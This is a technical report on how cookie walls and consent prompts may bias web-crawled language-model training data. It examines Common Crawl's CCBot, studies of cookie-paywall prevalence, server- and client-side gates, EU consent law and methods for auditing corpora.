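# Cookie walls and consent prompts as a source of selection bias in web-crawled training data for language models

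## Cookie walls, crawlers and training text

Large language models are programs that learn to continue a piece of text by training on very large collections of existing text, much of it from the web. Crawlers, which are programs that automatically request pages and save whatever the servers return, gather this text in bulk. Many websites, particularly in Europe, show new visitors a prompt about cookies and tracking, and some withhold their content until the visitor agrees. Crawlers generally do not click through these prompts as a person would.

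Prominent European newspapers are among the sites that hold content back behind a consent prompt, so a crawler that cannot get past the prompt might collect too little newspaper writing. This would be selection bias, whereas losing a random handful of sites would matter little to people who build models. No published study appears to have traced the effect from the prompt to a finished training corpus, so an auditor has to infer it from measurements of the steps in between.

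### How a cookie changes what a site sends

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange pages, is mostly stateless, meaning that nothing in it connects one request to the next. Servers make that connection with cookies, which are small pieces of data that a server asks a client, such as a browser or crawler, to store and send back with later requests. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) gives the example of a language setting. The server includes the header "Set-Cookie: lang=en-US" in its response, and the client saves the pair and includes the header "Cookie: lang=en-US" in its next request to that server. The server can also give the cookie an expiry date or limit it to certain hosts and paths. The IETF has since approved a successor to Barth's text that defines the same two headers (*Protocol Action*, 2025).

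Barth leaves the server free to ignore a returned cookie or use it for any purpose the application has, so one address can yield two different pages. A server can send the article if it receives a cookie recording consent, and a consent page if it receives no cookie. A client that never keeps cookies looks like a first-time visitor on every visit.

Besides cookies, a site's response may depend on the vantage point, meaning the network location from which the request comes. *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* (2024) notes that the choice of browser has affected whether a wall appears. It is therefore risky to refer to "the page at this address" without specifying the cookies, browser and network location used to request it.

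### Banners, walls and paywalls

A consent banner is any prompt that asks a visitor to accept or refuse tracking, whether or not it blocks the page. A cookie wall withholds the content until the visitor accepts tracking or, on some sites, pays a fee. A cookie wall that offers the payment option is a cookie paywall. The literature has no settled name for cookie paywalls. *Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) uses "pay-or-tracking wall", *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023) uses "cookiewall", and the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, uses "consent or pay" in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024).

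An ordinary subscription paywall is a different thing, because accepting cookies does not open it. The options compare as follows.

| Prompt | What the visitor can do | Reading without payment |
|---|---|---|
| Consent banner with free refusal | Accept, refuse or leave | Yes |
| Cookie wall without a payment option | Accept or leave | Yes, by accepting tracking |
| Cookie paywall | Accept, pay or leave | Yes, by accepting tracking |
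| Soft subscription paywall | Read a set number of articles, then subscribe | Up to the limit |
| Hard subscription paywall | Subscribe or leave | No |

In May 2018, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* became the first prominent European publisher with a cookie paywall, and *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* followed. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues report that European regulators regard cookie walls without a payment option as unlawful, which gives publishers a reason to add one. Publishers can also combine cookie walls with metered paywalls. A site might ask for consent and then allow 20 free articles a month, so a visitor who accepts tracking still reaches only part of the site. An auditor who attributes all the missing text to the cookie wall will therefore overestimate its effect.

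These categories don't determine what a crawler gets. Consent-gated content, which visitors are supposed to reach only after answering a consent prompt, can be blocked by the server or in the browser. With a server-side gate, the server sends a consent page or a redirect instead of the content. With a client-side gate, the server sends the content, and a script in the browser covers it or delays its display. The French sports site *L'Équipe* had a banner that covered about two-thirds of the screen and made reading practically impossible. A crawler that saves raw HTML would still get the article if the HTML contained it, but nobody can tell whether it did by looking at the screen.

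### From a link to a token

Suppose a German newspaper publishes an article behind a cookie wall, and the crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a Californian non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives the results away. Common Crawl may find the article's address through a link on another page or in the newspaper's sitemap, a machine-readable list of pages. It then adds the address to a database. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, for which Baack interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer, reports that this database held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. Consent handling can affect even this early step, because a crawler that had received a consent page instead of the newspaper's front page would have found none of the front page's links. The article's address would then have to reach the database some other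 way.

Common Crawl does not necessarily visit every address in its database. It ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a score that rises with the number of other domains that link to a domain, and counts direct links more than indirect ones. It then raises the priority of addresses it has not visited recently or at all, and stops at a monthly quota. If our article is selected, the crawler requests it. A server-side gate acts at this step, and the crawler receives the article, a consent page or a redirect.

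The crawler saves whatever the server returns in a WARC file, the standard format for storing requests, responses and metadata. Common Crawl publishes responses with a status code other than 200, the code for success, in a separate set of files. A redirect to a consent page therefore goes into that separate set, while a consent page sent with a 200 code is stored with the ordinary captures, as an article would be.

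Next, software extracts plain text from the HTML. Common Crawl provides its own extracted text in WET files, but some corpus builders extract the text themselves from the WARC files. If a banner's wording is part of the HTML, it can be extracted along with the article. The builders then filter the text, and Baack lists the usual methods: keeping only certain languages, dropping pages that contain blacklisted words, keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark, and training a classifier to keep pages that resemble a reference such as Wikipedia. Any of these might remove the consent text and keep the article, as intended, or discard the article because of the consent text attached to it.

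Deduplication removes repeated pages and passages, which can hide a large loss of text. If a newspaper returned the same consent page for a thousand articles, deduplication would reduce the thousand copies to about one, and the finished corpus would look clean even though the articles were missing. Finally, a tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens, the words and parts of words on which the model trains.

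Only some of these steps can be undone. A builder who finds that a filter was too harsh can go back to the WARC and run a better one. But Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Nor can a filter recover an article that the crawler requested but did not receive.

### Common Crawl as a sample

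Common Crawl's latest crawl, described in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), ran from 6 to 19 November and holds 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains. About 768 million of the page addresses were new to Common Crawl. Even so, Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the dataset "a sample of the web" and says that Common Crawl generally takes a "randomly selected subset" of a site.

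*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reports that a domain's centrality score helps decide both whether Common Crawl visits it and how many of its pages it takes, so a crawl is not a random sample in the statistical sense. Paris and colleagues, who work at Common Crawl, model the result as a persistent core of well-linked addresses that every crawl captures, plus a shifting remainder of which each crawl captures a fraction c. If the core makes up a share κ of all addresses, its share of any one crawl is κ / (κ + (1 − κ)c). With made-up values of κ = 0.2 and c = 0.25, a fifth of the addresses supplies half of the crawl. Large newspapers attract many links, so they plausibly belong to the core, and gates on a few of them could then remove more text from a corpus than their number suggests.

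Many training corpora start from Common Crawl because it is free, already collected and mostly text, while running a crawler at that scale is hard. Habit also plays a part. The BigScience project, which built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version partly because leaving it out would have made comparison with earlier models difficult. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 used filtered Common Crawl data. Common Crawl also supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3. Paris and colleagues trace several corpora to it, including C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC. Some large companies also run their own crawlers and disclose little about them, so a finding about Common Crawl may not apply to their models.

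The archive has well-known skews that consent prompts did not cause. English accounted for 42.08% of the November 2025 crawl and Russian, the next language, for 6.48%, according to figures in *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the English part of C4 leans towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. A shortage of German journalism in a corpus is therefore not enough to show an effect of cookie walls.

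### Lost, altered, or never part of the target

Selection bias arises when the way a sample is collected favours some kinds of item over others, in a respect that matters to the question being asked. In an invented set of 1,000 German-language news articles, 700 are on open sites and 300 are behind cookie walls. Politics makes up 20% of the open articles (140) and 60% of the walled ones (180), or 32% of the whole set. A crawler that misses every walled article collects 140 political articles out of 700, or 20%. If it misses only half of the walled articles, it collects 230 political articles out of 850, about 27%. If politics instead made up 32% of the articles on both kinds of site, the crawler could miss all 300 walled articles and politics would still be 32% of what it collected.

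Losing text from a crawl does not necessarily cause composition bias, a systematic difference between the mix of sites, languages or topics in a corpus and the mix in a stated target population. The bias depends on how much text is missing and how much it differs from the rest.

A site that loses text to consent prompts might also be crawled less often. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) considers giving more of the crawl budget to hosts whose pages score well with a quality classifier, and warns that this may reduce coverage of the languages, regions and content types that the classifier scores poorly. If the pages sampled from a newspaper were consent pages, the newspaper would presumably score badly and receive fewer visits. This is conjecture, but a crawler's operator could easily check it.

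Exclusion means that a page's content is missing from the crawl or the finished corpus, while distortion means that the page was captured in an altered form, for instance with consent text mixed into the article or in the wrong language. A consent page stored under an article's address counts as exclusion because the article is missing, but the crawl's index lists a successful capture, so anyone who audits by counting addresses will miss the loss. Distortion can also lead to exclusion when a filter rejects the altered page. Some distortion is unrelated to consent. Common Crawl cuts off very large files, at 5 MiB since March 2025 and at 1 MiB before that, and its American infrastructure tends to receive the English version of multilingual pages.

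Text can only be called missing relative to a defined population. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) states that the web "is not an enumerable population" and uses Common Crawl as the best available stand-in for the crawlable web. That choice is sensible for a study of how much web text machines now write, but it would not work for an audit of cookie walls, because the population would leave out every article that Common Crawl failed to capture.

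A more useful target might be all news articles that a visitor in Germany could read in a given month without paying. This includes articles behind a cookie paywall, which visitors can open by accepting tracking, but not those behind a hard subscription paywall. Evidence suggests that readers treat cookie-walled articles as open. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues examined nine large German publishers that introduced cookie paywalls and found no decline in traffic. At the one publisher where they could observe visitors' choices, most visitors accepted tracking and few paid. A broader target, such as everything that people read online, would also include pages that require a login. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl lacks those pages too, but cookie walls do not cause that gap.

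Even when the target article is known, its absence from one crawl is weak evidence that a gate kept it out. In the simplest model that Paris and colleagues use, a fraction α of addresses survives from one crawl to the next and each crawl samples a fraction c, so a fraction α(1 − c) is alive but unvisited in any given round. With α = 0.95 and c = 0.4, again purely for illustration, that fraction is 57%. A gated article would therefore more likely than not be absent even if its gate had no effect, so gated articles need to be compared with ungated articles on otherwise similar sites.

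The auditor then has to determine whether the crawl or later processing lost or altered consent-gated content, and whether that changed the make-up of the corpus relative to the target population. Comparing captures with what a consenting visitor would have seen can settle whether content went missing. To show that the make-up changed, the auditor also needs to know what the gated sites publish and how it differs from the content of other sites.

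## Listing the sites that use cookie walls

An auditor comparing gated articles with ungated ones first needs to know which sites are gated. No complete public register exists, so researchers have either searched popular sites for cookie walls or pooled existing lists. Nearly all of this work concerns cookie paywalls, because an offer to pay gives a detection program distinctive words to look for. The counts below leave out walls whose only option is acceptance, which lack those words.

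### Searching popular sites

The best-documented search is in *Thou Shalt Not Reject*. The researchers used Google's Chrome User Experience Report, which sorts each country's sites into broad popularity bands. They took the top 10,000 sites for Germany, Sweden, the United States, Brazil, South Africa, India and Australia, merged the lists, and kept the 45,222 domains they could reach from all eight of their cloud servers. They had two servers in the United States and one in each of the other six countries.

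At each site, BannerClick, a program that drives an automated Firefox browser, first looked for a consent banner. It then searched the banner's text for words about subscriptions, such as "abo" and "ad-free", and for prices, such as a number next to a euro sign. Of the 280 cookie paywalls that the researchers confirmed, 132 were in iframes, which are separate documents embedded in a page, and 76 were in shadow DOMs, which are parts of a page that ordinary searches skip. The other 72 were in the main document, so a detector that read only that document would have missed about three-quarters of the paywalls.

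BannerClick flagged 285 sites, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 280 of them had a cookie paywall, a precision of 98.2%. To look for walls BannerClick had missed, they examined screenshots of 1,000 randomly chosen sites. They found six walls, all of which BannerClick had flagged, and reported a recall of 100% on that sample. However, the sample is too small to rule out many missed walls. If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. None of the 994 unflagged sites in the sample had a wall, so up to 0.3% of the roughly 44,900 unflagged sites in the full list might have had one. That would be about 136 missed walls, compared with 280 found.

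The 280 walls amount to 0.6% of the sites visited, but the rate was 2.9% for the reachable sites in the German top 10,000 and 8.5% for the German top 1,000. Popular sites also had more walls in the pooled figures for all countries, where the rate was 1.7% for the top 1,000 sites of each country. More than a quarter of the walled sites were news and media sites, 9% were business sites and 7% dealt with information technology. An auditor who checks only newspapers will therefore miss most of the walled sites.

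### Why the lists are so German

The counts from each vantage point show two separate effects.

| Vantage point | Cookie paywalls seen | Of these, on that country's own top-10,000 list |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 280 | 259 |
| Sweden | 276 | 15 |
| US East | 197 | 0 |
| US West | 199 | 0 |
| Brazil | 196 | 0 |
| South Africa | 199 | 0 |
| India | 192 | 0 |
| Australia | 190 | 5 |

The middle column shows the effect of the visitor's location, and the right-hand column shows how much of the result comes from the German list. The reported rate of 2.9% implies that about 8,900 of the sites were on that list. The other 36,300 or so sites had 21 walls, a rate of about 0.06%. The overall figure of 0.6% therefore depends largely on which countries the researchers pooled, and is not a reliable estimate for the web as a whole or for Europe.

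The study had no target list for the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain or Austria. A French site could be included only if it was also popular in one of the seven chosen countries. Only two of the 280 walls were on .fr addresses and six on .it addresses, but we can infer almost nothing from these numbers about how common cookie paywalls are in France or Italy. The keywords included German, French, Italian and English terms for subscribing but no Spanish one, so BannerClick would generally have recognised a Spanish cookie paywall only if it displayed a price.

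A broader search, *Large-scale Detection of Cookie Paywalls* (Thunberg and Wallgren, 2023), also found mostly German sites. Thunberg and Wallgren crawled the million most popular sites and found 431 cookie paywalls. France came second with 42 and Italy third with 27, and only eight were outside Europe. Since the starting list did not favour Germany, the German lead is probably real. Its size is less certain, because they designed their detector around sites in Central Europe and warn that it was likely biased.

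Popularity lists also omit many smaller sites. Two services, contentpass and freechoice, supply publishers with cookie paywalls and sell readers a single subscription that covers every partner site. They claimed 219 and 167 partners in May 2023, but only 76 and 62 of these were among the 45,222 domains in *Thou Shalt Not Reject*. The services' partner lists are therefore a useful supplement, although adding them biases a list towards the countries where the services do business. The partner lists also change quickly, and contentpass listed 441 sites by the following year.

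Newer figures are scarce. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, by Rasaii, Dao and colleagues, reports July 2024 crawls of sites drawn from the 50,000 most popular worldwide. Of the 5,915 sites where their program accepted a consent banner, 90 (1.5%) had a cookie paywall. This percentage can't be compared with the 0.6% from 2023 because it excludes every site without a banner. Rasaii's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Understanding Impact of Banner Interaction on User Tracking via Web Cookies*, still relies on the 2023 count. No one appears to have published a country-level count for the United Kingdom, France, Italy or Spain in 2025 or 2026, so an audit that covers those countries will need its own crawl.

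### Location, browser and interaction

*To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* pooled 1,367 entries from four sources: 431 from Thunberg and Wallgren's crawl, 280 from *Thou Shalt Not Reject*, 441 from contentpass and 215 from freechoice. After the researchers removed duplicates and sites that did not show a cookie paywall, 804 remained. In June 2024 they visited these sites with 26 combinations of location, operating system and browser. Half of the visits came directly from Gothenburg in Sweden and half from New York through a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another location. The study measures how much the number of walls found depends on the visitor's set-up. It can't give a prevalence rate, because every site was on the list for having a wall.

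The crawler detected an average of 780 cookie paywalls from Sweden and 581 from the United States, about a quarter fewer. The 2023 study found a similar drop, about 30%, between its German and American vantage points. Common Crawl requests pages from American infrastructure, so a list compiled in Europe will include many sites that might not show a wall to Common Crawl's crawler.

Much of the difference seems to come from one supplier of consent software, Traffective, which also runs freechoice. On most combinations of browser and operating system, about 70% of the sites that showed a wall in Sweden but not in the United States used Traffective's software. Individual sites can also have their own rules. The Portuguese-language site pt.climate-data.org is popular in Brazil, but it showed its wall only to visitors from Germany and Sweden.

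Most publishers with a cookie paywall seem to show it to everyone, while ordinary consent banners depend more on the visitor's location. In a sample of 300 sites, Rasaii detected a banner on about 46% when visiting from Germany and 21% when visiting from the eastern United States. The paywall and banner samples contain different sites, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a crawler in the United States would still encounter some European cookie walls.

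The choice of browser usually made little difference, but Firefox on Windows in Sweden showed 78 fewer walls than any other Swedish configuration, and only one more than the highest American count. The researchers could not explain this, though about two-thirds of the sites that showed no wall in that configuration used consent software from Sourcepoint. A survey using only that configuration would have missed around a tenth of the list. Only 380 of the 804 sites showed a detectable wall in all 26 configurations, so it makes sense to record the conditions under which each wall appeared.

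Browser extensions can change the result even more. *Thou Shalt Not Reject* reports that turning on the ad blocker uBlock Origin with an optional set of filters removed the wall from 196 of 280 sites, and all but two of those 196 then worked normally. (This suggests that many of the walls are client-side.) A browser used to list cookie-wall sites should therefore have no such extensions.

Pilot crawls for *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* found some cookie walls that appeared only after a mouse movement or a scroll, and others that looked like ordinary banners until the visitor declined cookies. The study's crawler therefore checked each page again after moving the mouse, after scrolling, and after trying to click a reject button. Among the 380 sites with a wall in every configuration, the wall appeared immediately in about 99% of visits, and only 17 sites ever required a movement or a scroll.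 But the 380 sites probably include too few walls that are hard to trigger, because those are the most likely to go undetected in at least one configuration.

### Sites with a second paywall

*To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* uses the term "double paywall" for a cookie paywall with a second paywall behind it on certain articles. To find examples, the crawler accepted cookies and then opened up to three pages on each site, starting with any labeled "premium". It flagged 104 sites, and a hand check confirmed 93, or 11.6% of the 804. Because it opened at most three pages per site, the crawler could easily have missed others.

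Of the 93 sites, 73 were news sites, including those of *Die Zeit*, *Le Monde* and the Spanish newspaper *ABC*. Double paywalls made up 11% of the German cookie paywalls, 21% of the French and 35% of the Austrian. The French and Austrian percentages are based on only eight or nine sites each, so the ranking of countries could easily change with a better list. They also imply that the pooled dataset held about 38 French cookie paywalls, no more than Thunberg and Wallgren had found alone, so pooling made the list larger without improving its coverage of France.

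For sites like these, the auditor can use a list to decide where to look, but must label each article before counting it as missing because of a cookie wall.

### The law in December 2026

Cookie paywalls grew out of European rules on consent. The ePrivacy Directive requires a site to obtain consent before it stores or reads non-essential cookies on a visitor's device, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that consent be freely given. In March 2019 the Dutch data protection authority declared that a cookie wall with no way to decline fails the GDPR requirement. It reasoned that visitors who lose access by refusing have no real choice (Erkelens, 2019, *Cookie walls*).

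National authorities have disagreed about whether consent is freely given when the alternative costs money, and the question remains disputed. According to Thunberg and Wallgren, Austria accepts cookie paywalls because visitors have a choice, while France judges each case against a set of criteria.

The European Data Protection Board's opinion of April 2024 deals with large online platforms, so it did not settle the question for newspapers. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities had requested it, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues opinion on ‘pay or consent’ model for behavioral advertising*. Contentpass (2025), which has a commercial interest in a favourable answer, complained that everyone else still faced legal uncertainty. The Board's work programme for 2026 and 2027, published in February (EDPB, 2026), lists planned guidelines on "consent or pay" models. There is no sign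 that the Board had adopted them by early December 2026, but an auditor should check its most recent decisions.

The United Kingdom is outside this process. Contentpass contrasts the EU's uncertainty with "binding guidelines" from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. "Binding" is probably too strong, since a regulator's guidance normally interprets the law and does not add to it, but British publishers at least have guidance that addresses their situation.

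A larger change may come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the broadcasters' association ACT, the Commission's version would require sites to let users refuse with one click and forbid sites to ask again for six months. Sites would also have to honour consent choices sent automatically by browsers, although media companies would be exempt.

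The member states agreed a different position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that their text deletes the two articles containing the Commission's cookie rules. Under the text, sites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and cookies would need no consent for six listed purposes. None of this is law. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can start, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects that in about February 2027.

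Publishers are still lobbying over the outcome. In a statement of 3 December, EPC's *European press publishers warn Digital Omnibus consent rules could cut ad revenue* (2026), four press organisations objected that a mandatory "Reject all" button might be read as a right to enter a site without consenting or paying. They have an obvious interest in keeping cookie paywalls. But if the rule is read that way, the Commission's version would turn EU publishers' cookie paywalls into banners that let visitors refuse for free. Lists from 2023 and 2024 would then go out of date almost at once, though they would remain useful for auditing crawls from those years.

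### Combining lists and checking them by hand

An auditor can combine these sources as follows.

1. Choose the country, the month and the kinds of site that the target population covers. Take a popularity list for that country, then add small publishers from a news directory and the partner lists of cookie-paywall vendors.
2. Add the walls in the published research datasets, and keep a note of where each entry came from and when. Remove duplicates, but keep subdomains separate if they behave differently, as pt.climate-data.org does.
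3. Visit every site on the combined list, including those already known to have a wall, with a browser that holds no cookies from earlier visits. Do this from the target country and again from the crawler's vantage point. Open the front page and at least one article.
4. Search iframes and shadow DOMs as well as the main document, using phrases in the site's own language. Wait a few seconds and check again, then repeat the check after scrolling and after trying to refuse.
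5. Save a dated screenshot and record the result as a wall, no wall or a failed visit. After accepting tracking, look for a second paywall.

A visit counts as failed if the page blocks the browser as a suspected bot. A site that shows a cookie wall in the target country but not at the crawler's location needs a separate label, because the crawler may never have encountered the wall. If the crawl under audit is several years old, an entry from a dataset of that period is better evidence than a visit made today.

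The hand check should cover both flagged and unflagged sites. In an invented example, a program visits 10,000 sites and flags 300. The auditor inspects all 300 and confirms 290 walls, then inspects a random 500 of the 9,700 unflagged sites and finds two more. That rate of 0.4% suggests that the program missed about 39 walls. The estimated total is therefore 329, of which the program found 88%. If the 500 sites had contained no walls, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still have been 58 missed walls.

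Most sites in a purely random sample are unlikely to have a wall, so sampling popular sites and news sites separately, and at a higher rate than the rest, is more efficient. The auditor estimates the share of unflagged sites in each group that have a wall, multiplies it by the number of unflagged sites in that group, and adds up the results. Pooling the samples instead would exaggerate the number of missed walls, since the groups with the most walls would be overrepresented.

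A person should check at least part of the sample by visiting the sites in an ordinary browser instead of looking at the program's screenshots. Both *Thou Shalt Not Reject* and *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* warn that sites can recognise automated browsers and treat them differently. If a site hides its wall from the program, the wall will be missing from the screenshot too, and a person checking the screenshot will wrongly conclude that the site has no wall.

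## Working out what a crawler receives from a gated site

A list of cookie-wall sites records what a browser displayed to a visitor. A bulk crawler may receive something different from the same address, because it typically sends a plain HTTP request and saves the reply without displaying it. That reply may or may not contain the article, depending on how the site enforces its gate and how the crawler handles cookies, scripts and redirects. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, is worth examining first because so many corpora start from its captures.

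### How CCBot makes its requests

Common Crawl's FAQ describes its crawler, CCBot, as a version of the open-source crawler Apache Nutch, but does not mention cookies. The clearest public account is in a mailing-list thread, *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?* (Hanna, 2022), where Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, wrote that the crawler uses no cookies, submits no HTML forms and executes no JavaScript. It also sends no false user-agent string (the name a client gives itself) and uses no residential proxies, which would make its requests appear to come from private homes.

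"No cookies" could mean that CCBot discards the cookies it receives, or only that it starts without any. Apache Nutch's settings favour the first reading. Its option to send a Cookie header is on by default, but Nutch takes the header's value from a metadata field attached to each address. Operators can also list cookies for particular hosts in a file. An operator could use either method to give the crawler a consent cookie in advance, but neither makes Nutch save a cookie from one response and return it with the next request.

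The settings file alone can't show whether Nutch handles cookies, because Nutch can send requests through several interchangeable plugins. The title of one Apache Nutch change, *Protocol httpclient to disable cookies if http.enable.cookie.header is false*, suggests that the httpclient plugin once handled cookies even when an operator had turned them off. CCBot appears to use a different library, OkHttp, which Common Crawl mentions in its note on the March 2026 crawl. OkHttp (2017) leaves cookies to a component called a cookie jar, and one available jar never accepts any.

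Common Crawl also runs its own modified copy of Nutch, as Nagel confirmed in *CommonCrawl code* (Niyazov, 2017). Its production settings for the language header and redirects differ from Apache's defaults, so others may too.

CCBot therefore very probably neither stores nor returns cookies, but the evidence is mainly one line in a 2022 message from Nagel, who also warned there that Common Crawl's methods change over time. An auditor can check a particular crawl using its WARC files, which hold the complete request as well as the response, according to *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024). If a host sent CCBot a Set-Cookie header, the auditor can see whether CCBot's later requests to that host included a Cookie header.

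In June 2026, Common Crawl announced a guide for site owners in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*. A marketing agency's summary, Relevant Audience's *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, reports that CCBot does not execute JavaScript, so a page that needs a script to load its text is archived as an "empty shell". CCBot also does not capture the images, style sheets and other files that a browser would load with the page, according to Nagel's slides *Common Crawl* (2023).

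CCBot follows redirects. By default, Nutch notes the new address and fetches it later, but Nagel explained in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries* (Thompson, 2017) that CCBot requests it immediately. Common Crawl stores each response under the address that CCBot requested, so a redirect and the page it leads to become separate records.

According to Nagel's slides, the crawler runs in a data center in Northern Virginia and sends the language header "en-US,en;q=0.5", which requests English. A German newspaper's consent host might therefore send CCBot an English prompt if it supports several languages. The slides are almost four years old, but Common Crawl now publishes CCBot's address ranges, so an auditor can look up where they are today.

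All of this applies to Common Crawl's main crawl. Its news crawl uses different software, StormCrawler, so an auditor whose corpus includes news crawl data should check how that crawl handles cookies.

### Gates on the server

Suppose a newspaper redirects every visitor without a consent cookie to a separate consent host. The following trace uses an invented newspaper and omits most headers.

```
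GET /politik/haushalt HTTP/1.1
Host: www.zeitung.example
User-Agent: CCBot/2.0

HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: //consent.zeitung.example/?back=/politik/haushalt

GET /?back=/politik/haushalt HTTP/1.1
Host: consent.zeitung.example
User-Agent: CCBot/2.0

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html

<h1>Mit Werbung weiterlesen oder Abo abschließen</h1>
```

The heading on the last line offers a choice between reading on with advertising and subscribing. A reader using a browser could accept the advertising, and the site would then set a cookie and send the browser back to the article, but CCBot stops at the consent page.

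Common Crawl stores the 302 response in its separate set for unsuccessful requests, which Nagel's *Data Sets Containing Robots.txt Files and Non-200 Responses* (2016) introduced. It stores the consent page in the main WARC files under the consent host's address, and the page's wording in the extracted text. The article is in neither place. If the consent host's robots.txt file forbids crawling, CCBot should not fetch the consent page either, and only the redirect will remain.

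A large newspaper could redirect CCBot to the consent host thousands of times. Apache Nutch has an option to skip a redirect target that the crawler has recently queued, and its developers name a page to accept or decline cookies as a typical target of repeated redirects. The option is off by default, but Common Crawl may well use it, since Nagel contributed the code in *Merge pull request #505* (Apache Nutch). With the option on, a crawl could contain thousands of redirects but only a handful of consent pages, so counting consent pages would greatly underestimate the loss. However, the option compares complete addresses, and the consent address in the trace above includes the article's path. Each article therefore has a different target, and Nutch would skip none of them.

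A server can also send the consent page at the article's own address with a 200 code, which leaves no redirect to find.

Both designs might also reduce later visits to the article. In the 2017 thread that Thompson started, Nagel described how Nutch compared checksums of fetched pages. When several addresses had identical content, Nutch marked all but one as duplicates, and CCBot revisited those less often. Nutch also marked addresses that redirected to a page it already knew, and Common Crawl deleted duplicates that had been absent from its seed lists for more than four months. If a thousand articles led to the same consent page, CCBot would presumably have revisited most of their addresses less often, and some might have been deleted from the database. A time stamp in the consent page would change the checksum and prevent a match by content.

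Redirects are common enough for this rule to matter. After the September 2017 crawl, the database held 2.9 billion of them, and Nutch had marked 1.15 billion as duplicates. But Nagel attributed the problem to sites that redirect outdated links to a home page or login page, so the totals don't measure how common consent redirects are.

A site can also use a redirect to test whether the client keeps cookies. The server answers the first request with a cookie and a redirect, perhaps to the same address. It then sends the article if the client returns the cookie, and repeats the redirect otherwise. CCBot would presumably follow the redirects until it reached its limit, and Common Crawl would store one or more redirects but no article.

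Older examples of this problem exist outside consent gates. In a Mozilla bug report, a nytimes.com reader's browser stopped with a redirect-limit error after the site tried to renew an old login cookie. Google's *URLs not followed errors* lists cookie requirements among the reasons its crawler might fail to reach a page.

A client can pass a cookie test by returning the cookie without agreeing to anything, so the test alone is not a consent gate. The auditor should attribute the missing article to the crawler's cookie handling unless the site withholds the article even from clients that return the test cookie.

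A gate that covers the front page also hides its links from CCBot, but the crawler can find articles in other ways. According to Nagel's slides, Common Crawl drew about 4 billion candidate addresses from sitemaps, about 4 billion from links in the preceding crawl, and about 1.5 billion from a shallow crawl that included home pages. A newspaper with a public sitemap could therefore still have its articles on CCBot's list even if a gate covers its front page.

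### Gates in the browser

With an overlay on delivered HTML, the exchange is shorter.

```
GET /politik/haushalt HTTP/1.1
Host: www.tageblatt.example
User-Agent: CCBot/2.0

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html

<article><p>Der Bundestag hat am Freitag ...</p></article>
<script src="/consent-wall.js"></script>
```

The article is already in the first response. A browser would then download and run consent-wall.js, which would cover the text until the reader made a choice. CCBot doesn't run the script, so Common Crawl stores the whole article.

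Most sites with cookie walls probably send the article before the visitor responds to the wall. In the ad-blocker test in *Thou Shalt Not Reject*, about 70% of the sites worked normally without their wall, which would be unlikely if their servers were withholding the articles. Some of the remaining sites may have server-side gates, and others may be missing from the blocker's filter lists. The result is only indirect evidence of what CCBot receives, because the browser still ran the sites' other scripts, some of which may have loaded the articles.

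The wall's text will often be missing from the capture. About three-quarters of the walls in that study were in iframes or shadow DOMs. An iframe's contents normally come from a separate file that CCBot doesn't fetch as part of the page, and scripts usually build shadow DOMs. The remaining quarter might have their text in the article's HTML, though scripts may have added some of those too. So an article captured without any wall text may still come from a site that had a wall.

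Some sites could first send a page shell, perhaps with a headline and a summary, and have a script request the article after the visitor accepts. This design falls between a server-side and a client-side gate. Common Crawl would store the shell with a 200 status code and miss the article.

CCBot would store the same shell if the script loaded the article regardless of consent. To find the cause, the auditor can open the page in a browser before and after accepting cookies. If the article loads both times, CCBot missed the article because it runs no scripts, and the cookie wall made no difference. The auditor should also search the raw HTML, because some sites include the article there as data for a script to display. In that case the WARC contains the text, although ordinary text extraction will probably skip it.

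### The dispute over paywalled articles

The closest documented parallel is the subscription paywall. On 4 November 2025, *The Atlantic* published Alex Reisner's investigation of Common Crawl. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, Reisner explains that many news sites briefly show the full text of an article before a script checks whether the reader subscribes and hides the text from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that script, so it gets the full article. Reisner estimates that Common Crawl's archives contain millions of articles from news organisations including *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*.

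PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that *The New York Times* counted at least 16 million unique records from its sites in Common Crawl for its lawsuit against OpenAI. A record can be any kind of page and may contain only part of an article, so the count doesn't measure how many subscriber-only articles Common Crawl captured in full.
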